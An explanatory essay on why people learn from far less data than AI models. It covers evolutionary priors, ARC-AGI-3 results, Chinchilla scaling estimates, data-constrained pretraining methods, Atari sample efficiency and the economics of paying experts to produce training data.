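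The training text wouldn't fit in the genome either, since 40 trillion tokens hold about 27,000 times as much information. Much of the genome also seems to do very little. In 2014, Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8% of it, or 60 megabytes, and that part has to build the rest of the body as well as the brain. So we can't have inherited anything like the contents of a training set. But the 100 million words a twelve-year-old has heard also hold about 60 megabytes of information, so the genome could still provide a useful head start.

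The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. The genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, so it must contain rules for growing them. Zador argues that such rules can still produce a lot of innate ability, such as a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth. In 2024, he and colleagues compressed the weights of several artificial networks by orders of magnitude. Some networks they rebuilt from the compressed weights performed nearly as well before any training as fully trained networks.

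A small genome could encode a rough version of a much larger set of weights, which weakens Patel's argument. But such compression works only where the weights follow a pattern, so it might give a baby some sense of objects or faces, but hardly the vocabulary of English.

Patel suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far each batch of examples shifts the weights. A loss function defines what the learner is trying to get right. Patel credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more. On this view, the genome specifies innate rewards that steer what the rest of the brain learns.

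Even a crude reward could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Newborns tend to turn towards anything that looks roughly like a face, even a simple arrangement of dark blobs. Specifying this preference takes very little genetic information, but the preference leads babies to look at the people who will talk to them. It could plausibly improve years of experience, though nobody knows how many examples it saves. Engineers have had modest success with changing what a language model is trained to predict, as with GPT-BERT in the BabyLM Challenge.

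If evolution mainly gave people rewards and learning rules, then their head start is largely a better way of learning. In that case, saying that people inherit an advantage would be nearly the same as saying that their brains learn more from each example.

### Skills too new for evolution

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, tried to separate inherited knowledge from better learning. He accepted that evolution may have given people a great deal of useful knowledge for seeing, hearing and moving. He said that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home, and that evolution might explain this too.

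But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concluded that people may "have just better machine learning, period". He also included language in the argument, but it is a weaker example because people have been talking long enough that evolution could have adapted their brains to it.

One reply is that we learn new subjects using abilities that evolved before those subjects existed. Babies and monkeys have a rough sense of number, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that reading reuses parts of the brain that evolved to recognise objects. People also designed algebra and programming languages to suit their own minds. A notation that nobody could learn would have fallen out of use, so the ones we have are probably unusually easy for our brains to learn.

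Another reply is that people aren't very quick at mathematics. A student may have had nearly 2,000 hours of lessons before reaching calculus, and many never get that far. That is slow compared with a foal learning to walk, but it is still far less practice than a model gets.

These replies weaken Sutskever's argument but don't refute it. He gives good reason to think that people don't rely on inherited knowledge of each subject. People might still inherit general expectations, such as that the world contains objects governed by simple rules. But expectations general enough to help with algebra, programming and contract law are hard to distinguish from a better learning method.

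AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle the question. Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof would show how good a model can become, not how little practice it needs. Patel made the same distinction in the interview, saying that models already beat the average person at mathematics but may still be worse at learning it.

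### An educated adult and a pretrained model

It is fairer to compare an educated adult with a pretrained model on a task that is new to both. Defenders of current methods say that in-context learning lets models learn such tasks about as quickly as people do. A good model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Models have nearly mastered both versions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second.

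ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), at each step a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 numbers, which stand for 16 colours, and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal. To score 100%, it has to finish every level in no more actions than the typical person who finished that level.

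That makes ARC-AGI-3 a rare direct test of sample efficiency, because people and models learn the same thing and their experience is measured in actions. The human scores come from sessions in San Francisco, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, where 458 members of the public had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each one. In the 25 games with public records, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The success rate for each game ranged from 2 of 14 players to 10 of 10. The human standard is the median among those who completed a level, so it is higher than an average member of the public would reach.

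The table shows how quickly models caught up. It gives separate scores for two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other version also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, condensing it when it gets too long.

| Model | Date (2026) | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
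| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

When GPT-6 Astra kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. At least in this setting, a pretrained model now needs less experience than a person to learn something new.

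Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the near-perfect score depends on the software around the model. The software clearly matters, since preserving and condensing the earlier GPT-5.6's reasoning tripled that model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But people also remember their earlier thinking as they play a game. A player who forgot everything except their written notes after each move would do badly too, so letting the model keep its reasoning seems to make its test closer to the human one.

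Other harnesses have had similar effects. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights. However, the system replayed games on which it had scored below 80, while people had only one attempt. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 76% on the competition's public leaderboard with a freely available model on a single graphics card. Nobody trained that model on the test games, so it had to learn each one from its context and the files it wrote.

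Ordinary pretraining isn't enough for this. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on the first version of the test but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The leading companies don't disclose what made the difference, but it was likely practice on other interactive tasks. The games in the main test are secret, but examples of such games have been public since March, and a company could easily have a model practise on thousands of similar ones. If Astra was trained this way, it still learned each game quickly, but it may have started with a much better prior for this kind of game than the people had.

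### Do the games favour human eyes?

Another objection is that ARC-AGI favours people because of how they see. The games require only core knowledge, such as an understanding of objects. A person looking at the coloured grid immediately sees shapes, and may guess that the one that moves is the player. A model that receives the grid as 4,096 numbers has to work out that some of them form an object. Dubey and colleagues showed how much people depend on such cues, so people's speed on ARC-AGI-3 must come from vision as well as learning.

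The bias favours people, so it may help to explain why models did so badly in March, but not why they now do so well. If anything, it makes the recent scores more impressive. We could measure the bias by redrawing the ARC-AGI-3 games with decoys and misleading colours and testing people and models again, but nobody seems to have done this.

Models also have misleading priors. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from their training data, much as Dubey and colleagues' players assumed the princess was the goal. Models also noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or beat a level without learning how the game worked.

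A small prior can help a lot on the older puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the examples, helped by hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. The best models score far higher, but the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

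Small networks can also solve some ARC-AGI puzzles without pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It scored 44% on the first version of ARC-AGI but only 7% on the second. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, has since reached 36% on the second. So a few well-chosen assumptions can replace a lot of data, at least on puzzles that Chollet built around a few ideas, and a genome is easily large enough to encode assumptions of that kind.

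### Skills that take longer than ten minutes

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said we don't know how robust the ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks. ARC Prize also warns that its games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and clear goals, and doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

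The games are also short. Participants tried about nine in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each. The scores therefore show that models can match people at what a person learns in ten minutes, but most jobs take months or years to learn.

Patel bases his reply to the defenders of current methods on longer-lasting skills. Even if pretraining only makes up for evolution, he argues, that doesn't explain why a pretrained model needs so much expert data for each further skill. Companies can't simply let the model practise, he explains, because trial and error works only if the model sometimes gets the right answer. A thousand attempts will produce about one success if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, but almost certainly none if it succeeds once in a billion. Experts therefore have to supply examples until the model succeeds often enough to learn by itself.

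This objection is serious, but it relies on how much data companies use, which may be more than a model needs. Companies sell the same trained model to millions of customers, so they have good reason to pay for extra examples even if the gain in reliability is small. Few customers would accept software that made mistakes for months while people corrected it, as a trainee does. A better test would give a model and a new employee the same first month in an unfamiliar job, with the same manuals and corrections from colleagues, and count the mistakes each still made at the end.

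## Could bigger models or more computing per example close the gap?

Besides a good prior, a larger network or more computing per example can help a learner manage with less data. Researchers have tried both with language models, and the largest reductions in data so far are between tenfold and twentyfold. But people learn from tens of thousands of times fewer words than models do.

### The size of a brain

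People learn partly by changing the strengths of their synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, much as a model learns by changing its parameters. A human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses. The leading companies keep the sizes of their models secret, but Patel guesses in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that they have about 5 trillion parameters, which would give the brain at least 20 times as many synapses as a model has parameters. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same loss, so some people expect the gap to close as models grow.

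The brain is also very large for the amount of language it gets. A twelve-year-old who has heard 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, has about 750,000 synapses for every token. A compute-optimal language model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens. The difference makes sense because a child can't listen to a thousand childhoods' worth of speech, while a company can usually get more text more cheaply than it can train a larger model.

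But nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex took an artificial network five to eight layers deep. That suggests a brain does more computation than its synapse count implies. However, much of the behavior they imitated may serve no purpose. Byrnes compares the neuron to a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to describe physically but only switches on and off in a computer.

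The brain also seems to use its synapses wastefully. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern points out that children can recover well from losing a large part of the brain, and that ravens and parrots are clever with very small ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had about a thousandth as many parameters as a brain has synapses, but it seemed to store far more than a thousandth of what a person knows. Some synapses also duplicate each other's work. The visual cortex needs a separate edge detector for each part of the scene, whereas a convolutional network needs only one for the whole scene. The brain's real advantage in size could therefore be much more or much less than 20-fold.

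### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel tests the argument from size with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The formula gives the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A larger model reduces only the second term, so once that term is close to zero, making the model even larger hardly reduces the loss.

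To see how much data growth could save, we can start from a compute-optimal model. For a fixed amount of computing, making *N* 1% larger means making *D* about 1% smaller. This lowers the second term by about α% and raises the third by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

The second term is therefore β/α times the third, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β. An infinitely large model has no second term, so it reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data, *D*′, where

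*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β

and so

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.339 and β at 0.285, which gives an 8.5-fold saving. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their values, 0.348 and 0.366, give a 7.1-fold saving.

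The same method gives the saving for a model that grows by a finite amount.

| Growth in the model | Reduction in data, original constants | Reduction in data, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter and Patel's guess is right, a model the size of a brain would need about a quarter of the data. The published training sets contain at least 30,000 times as many words as a person learns from, so even an infinitely large model would still need more than 3,000 times as many words as a person.

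The saving in text is larger when the original model is small relative to its training data. Companies often train such models because they are cheaper to run. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model would need about 160 times less text to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. For a 5-trillion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens, the saving would be only about fivefold.

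### Where the formula becomes unreliable

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on each piece of text only once, and most of the models had plenty of text. The formula fits worst where a model had very little text for its size. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the losses in those runs were far higher than the formula predicts. A brain given only as many words as a twelve-year-old has encountered would have about 300,000 times fewer tokens per parameter than that cutoff.

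The formula also assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that large models benefited more from extra text than small ones did. A larger model therefore helps less when text is scarce, so the argument from size looks weaker than it does under the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) also links the formula's terms for model size and amount of text. On one set of training runs, its formula cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two thirds, though it did little better than Chinchilla's on the furthest extrapolations.

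Loss is also a doubtful way to compare models with people. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than a person can, although it is far less capable. We can use the formula to estimate how much text a larger model needs to predict equally well, but not how much it would need to become as competent as a person.

Finally, the formula describes one way of training. A model that learned differently might have other constants or follow another formula altogether.

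### Reading the same text many times

The supply of computing is growing much faster than the supply of text, so several groups have asked how good a model they can train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four passes is nearly as good as training on new text, according to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). After many more passes, a model starts to overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

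Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, reduced overfitting with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. For their larger models, trained on 200 million tokens, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual strength. They also averaged the predictions of several models (an ensemble). Each model starts from different random numbers and learns somewhat different patterns, so their errors partly cancel out.

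With the heavier weight decay, a single model of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as ordinary training would with 2.1 times as much text. An ensemble of five such models did as well as ordinary training would with 3.75 times as much. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinite number of infinitely large models would match 5.2 times as much. They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, so getting most of the benefit doesn't require running several models.

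These results show how much the Chinchilla formula depends on the training method. With the corrected constants, it gives 3.73 as the lowest loss any model could reach on 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of eight models, each with only 300 million parameters, reached 3.32. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text and tokenizers.

But the results don't favour brain-sized models. For a single model of *N* billion parameters with heavy weight decay, Kim and colleagues fitted a loss of

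3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02.

At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is 3.47. If the curve holds, an infinitely large model would lower it by only another 0.04 under this method.

Without heavier weight decay, a larger model can even do worse. Hotta and colleagues, who built the looped model for the BabyLM Challenge, also trained deeper ordinary models on the same 100 million words. Going from 12 layers to 24 and then 48 lowered the score on BLiMP, the grammar test, from 75.2% to 73.8% and then 70.8%, although the deeper models fitted their training text better. The looped model, which reuses its 12 layers, took as much computing as the 48-layer one and scored 76.2%. That was one point above the ordinary 12-layer model, a difference that could be due to chance, so the extra computing on each word improved grammar little or not at all.

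Kim and colleagues made their largest saving in data, 17.5-fold, when they gave a finished model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. Part of the gain came from training the ensemble with smaller batches than the other model used.

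*q0*, by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), reports the largest saving for models trained from scratch. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is within the range for a twelve-year-old. Training ran in short cycles. At the start of each cycle, the program changed the parameters in large steps to move the model away from its current solution. It then took smaller and smaller steps until the model settled on a new solution, and saved a copy. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learned to match the predictions of the one before. At the end, the program averaged the copies' predictions, after working out how much weight to give each one.

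After 960 passes in total, the combined copies matched ordinary training on 12.9 times as much text. The models processed 96 billion tokens of repeated text to save about 1.2 billion tokens of fresh text. They still scored only 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing would get about 25%.

Rereading takes time as well as computing. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) warns that the best settings can require a prohibitive number of training steps. These steps have to run one after another, so adding processors can't remove the delay.

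### Hiding some of the words

Another way to get more from repeated text is to train a diffusion language model on it. On every pass, the training program hides a random selection of tokens and the model predicts them from the rest, so one sentence provides many different exercises. Several groups reported that these models overtake ordinary ones when both train many times on the same small amount of text.

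The advantage of diffusion models mostly came from comparing them with badly tuned ordinary models. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for an ordinary model. With much heavier weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also traces most of the benefit to hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models can match it with similar safeguards against overfitting.

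Xu and colleagues then trained ordinary models on the hidden-word exercise as well as next-token prediction. The table compares the resulting saving with the others.

| Method | Fresh text | Equivalent to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.1 times as much text | Tuned training with the usual weight decay |
| The same, ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 3.75 times | Tuned training with the usual weight decay |
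| Hidden words (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million | 1.3 times | Heavy weight decay alone |
| Cycles and saved copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | 12.9 times | The standard model of a data-efficiency contest |

We can't multiply these savings together, because the methods overlap. Mandal and colleagues already used heavy weight decay and an ensemble, which had brought their starting point to about 10 times.

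### Making new data from old text or none

A model can also generate extra training text. In a 2025 method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Zitong Yang and colleagues found pairs of similar documents in a collection and trained a model to generate one from the other. They then used it to generate new documents on the same subjects. Adding these to the original text produced up to about 60% of the improvement on question-answering tests that 20 times as much real text would have produced. The method needs extra computing to match the documents, train the model and generate the text.

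Lee and colleagues (2026) tried training models on data from cellular automata, which contained no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding one of a few symbols. At every step, the same rule gives each cell a new symbol that depends on its neighbours. The rules were small random networks, with a different one for each sequence of grids, so a model had to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. After training on 164 million tokens of this data, a model learned to predict text with 5.7% lower perplexity than one without that training. The method seemed to give a model a useful prior, a tendency to look for hidden rules, with little extra training.

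In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% gain from practice on automata, but it disappeared when they started some of the model's parameters from smaller random numbers. That change improved both models, but it helped the one without practice more. When they held total computing equal, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of real text lowered the loss more than using part of the computing on automata.

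Adding practice to the full training on text did help when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens to read, but not when it had a billion. A child hears about as much language as there was in the smaller training sets, so this fits the idea that a simple, general prior matters most to learners who get little language. The effect is small, though, and Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from the automata once they began to read text.

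### Two hours of Atari

AI agents can learn from less real experience by practising in situations they simulate themselves. Hafner and colleagues used this approach with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *EfficientZero V2* with much less data in simpler games.

Their program learns to do four things together: turn the screen into a list of numbers, predict the next list and the reward an action will bring, suggest promising actions, and estimate how much reward will follow from a given position. Before each move, it picks several actions and predicts what would follow from each. It drops the less promising ones and searches the rest further until one is left. It then learns to suggest the actions this search selected, so the next search starts from better suggestions. It also re-evaluates old moves using what it has learned since, so it can still learn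 from a poorly played early game long afterwards.

In the Atari 100k test, a program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Researchers put the scores on a common scale:

(program's score − score of random play) / (human score − score of random play)

A result of 1 is human level. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player can get used to each game within the same limit. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 games. The table shows some of its best and worst games, with human scores from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

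| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Person | On the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 1,971 | 12.6 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,503 | 7.5 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 35,829 | 4.0 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,128 | 0.18 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,055 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 69,571 | 0.001 |

The first three games supply more than a third of the total behind that average, so the median is a better guide. The program does best where quick reactions bring frequent points. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who searches a city for clues, and points are rare. A program that hasn't found a clue has nothing to learn from, and it can't usefully simulate parts of the game it has never seen. A person already knows what a detective does. When Dubey and colleagues hid the cues that let people use this kind of knowledge in a game, players played much more slowly.

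Newer programs still explore poorly. The best one in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) averaged 1,205 on Alien and 292 on Amidar, a maze game in which people score about 1,720.

Byrnes objects to calling this kind of learning sample-efficient in comparisons with people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing itself tens of millions of times. If it had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still want to know about the millions of simulated games. A person who plays chess in their head isn't paying attention to much else, so imagined practice takes up part of a lifetime too. He makes the same objection about rereading text.

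Whether he is right depends on what we want to know. A company that is short of robot data cares only about real attempts, because imagined ones don't damage anything. If we want to explain how people learn so fast, we have to count imagined practice too, unless the brain can do a great deal of it quickly and without our noticing. Some evidence suggests it can do a little. Resting rats replay the brain activity from a run through a maze many times faster than they ran it. But Byrnes doubts that people run huge numbers of unconscious simulations, and nobody has shown that they do.

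### Does learning from less have to cost more?

Samuel Knoche, a writer on AI, is the critic who thought a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 might learn to drive from two years of experience. He and Byrnes agree that current AI lacks part of what makes people learn so well. Byrnes expects somebody to discover a very different learning method, so efficient that one gaming graphics card could train an AI to human level from scratch. Knoche instead thinks the missing ingredients will resemble today's algorithms and will need more computing.

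Most of the experiments so far fit Knoche's view. Ensembles, rereading, synthetic text and imagined play all save data by using more computing. A few improvements, such as heavier weight decay and better starting numbers, need almost no extra computing, but they reduce the data needed by a factor of only about two. The cellular automata seemed to save both data and computing until Stern and colleagues improved the model used for comparison.

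The brain is better evidence for Byrnes. In 2020, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what a human brain does. Over eighteen years that comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, whereas the largest AI training runs use more than 10²⁶. If this is right, people learn with far less computing as well as far less data. But the estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low, and it leaves out the long evolutionary search that produced the brain. Models also learn far more facts than any person does.

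If the brain has a special learning method, nobody has found it. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that nerve cells could plausibly follow, but Gwern points out that these do no better than the standard way of training networks and often do worse. He suggests that the brain learns efficiently because of its size after all, combined with a different way of training. On this theory, a greatly oversized network trained on a small, varied set of examples, with very large changes to its parameters at each step, would perform badly for most of its training and then settle on solutions that generalise as people's do.

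Byrnes finds this story coherent but thinks it is wrong, because brains differ from language models in too many other ways. Brains keep learning throughout life, for instance, and the cortex's circuits look nothing like a language model's layers. Kim and colleagues' results also count against Gwern's theory, since a single model stopped gaining much from size at around a billion parameters. But Kim and colleagues didn't train with the very large steps Gwern recommends. He proposes testing the idea on models with trillions of parameters, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

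## Is sensory data or sample efficiency what limits AI now?

None of these methods comes close to human sample efficiency, but whether that matters depends on what we want AI to do. An AI would have to become competent on a few hundred million words to learn the way people do. It could use a hundred thousand times as much data to match what people can do, as long as somebody could supply it. It wouldn't need to match people at most things to change science or the economy, since even a program that could only prove theorems would transform mathematics.

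### What models have done without learning like people

By October 2026, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate, and it had been unproven since 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he began with a simpler version of the problem, then steered the search towards a case where he could try to combine two ideas. He says Claude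 made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Two organisations that look after Lean and its library endorsed it the next day.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

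Companies also train the leading models on images, and often on video and sound, so these results don't show what a model can learn from text alone. But the images probably weren't decisive in mathematics. When Wu and colleagues replaced every picture in a model's training data with a blank, its scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed. The pictures these companies use are also very unlike a child's continuous experience. So an AI can do research-level mathematics without sensory experience like a child's, though it has trained on far more text than any mathematician could read.

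A proof checker also reduces the need for human examples. A model can attempt a problem a million times, and the checker can test each attempt, so the model can learn from its own successes.

### Teaching skills one at a time

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI has improved in recent years mainly because companies have trained it on broader and better data, with little clear progress in sample efficiency. He treats reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, as a way of making data. The model makes many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts.

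As evidence, Patel points to an estimate from Epoch AI that models with downloadable weights are only four months behind the best closed ones. A company can copy a rival's data by training on the answers the rival's model gives to the public, but it can't copy hidden training tricks this way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if tricks drove most of the progress. This evidence is suggestive at best, since companies can also get the tricks when researchers change jobs, publish their methods or rediscover each other's.

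In programming, a computer can check whether code runs and passes its tests. No such automatic check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like. The Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a project on which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and then someone else reviewed it.

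Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour for such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a company that supplies these experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). About 91% of that came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor paid about two thirds of the total, or some $410 million, to the experts. If they earned $100 an hour on average (a guess), they worked about 4 million hours in those six months, equivalent to 4,000 full-time employees. In November, Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing as models improve, though he is Mercor's chief executive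 and has an interest in saying so.

### Why inefficient training can still pay

Patel imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would die before finishing and, even if they did finish, could work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading once and use what it learned in billions of sessions.

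We can see how this works with some made-up numbers. Suppose a company hires 300 lawyers for 200 hours each, at $150 an hour, to teach a model to draft one type of contract. That comes to 60,000 hours and $9 million. A trainee learns the same skill from 500 hours of a senior lawyer's time, which costs $75,000, and goes on to draft 5,000 such contracts. Leaving out the trainee's wages and the cost of computing,

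cost of teaching per contract = total cost of teaching / number of contracts drafted.

Teaching the trainee costs $15 per contract. The model needed 120 times as much expert time, but if customers use it to draft 90 million contracts, teaching it costs 10 cents per contract. The model becomes cheaper than the trainee after 600,000 contracts. If the world needs only 10,000, teaching the model costs $900 per contract. Low sample efficiency therefore adds little to the cost of common tasks but may make rare ones too expensive to teach.

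Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, thinks the field pays too much attention to sample efficiency. In a comment on Dwarkesh Patel's essay, he compares this to planning a career around your weaknesses instead of your strengths. The brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but Lambert says that achieving it in machines might take $100 trillion of research, and that current methods are certain to transform society. Patel replied that he agrees companies should keep scaling what works. He studies the gap in efficiency between people and AI because it shows what AI still lacks, and because an AI that learned as efficiently as a person and could also be copied and trained on far more data would be much more powerful than today's models.

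### Expert examples or better methods?

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that human experts are behind most of the progress. In *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), a debate with Patel, he estimates that AI companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel answers that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. A cheap input can indeed be essential, so the spending ratio is weak evidence of how much the data matters.

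Greenblatt's better argument is that training tasks have improved because companies have learned which tasks to build and how to structure them, and now use a great deal of AI labour to build them. He would expect a company with today's methods and very few experts to do well even compared with one that had many experts and 2024 methods. He has also estimated that limiting each company to about $100 million a year for examples written or labelled by experts would slow AI progress by less than 25%. That limit would probably be a deep cut for the largest customers, since Mercor alone received about $560 million from model developers in half a year.

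If Patel were right that each skill needs its own examples, we would expect models to improve mainly where companies hire experts. Greenblatt thinks they improve more widely. For instance, Anthropic doesn't seem to employ many mathematicians or security experts to label data, but its models keep getting better in both fields. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* also rejects the idea that AI can learn a skill only from examples of it. The Riemann proof offers some support for this, because no training set contained one to imitate. However, the training data contained a lot of other mathematics, and Patel's view allows for models combining what they know in somewhat new ways.

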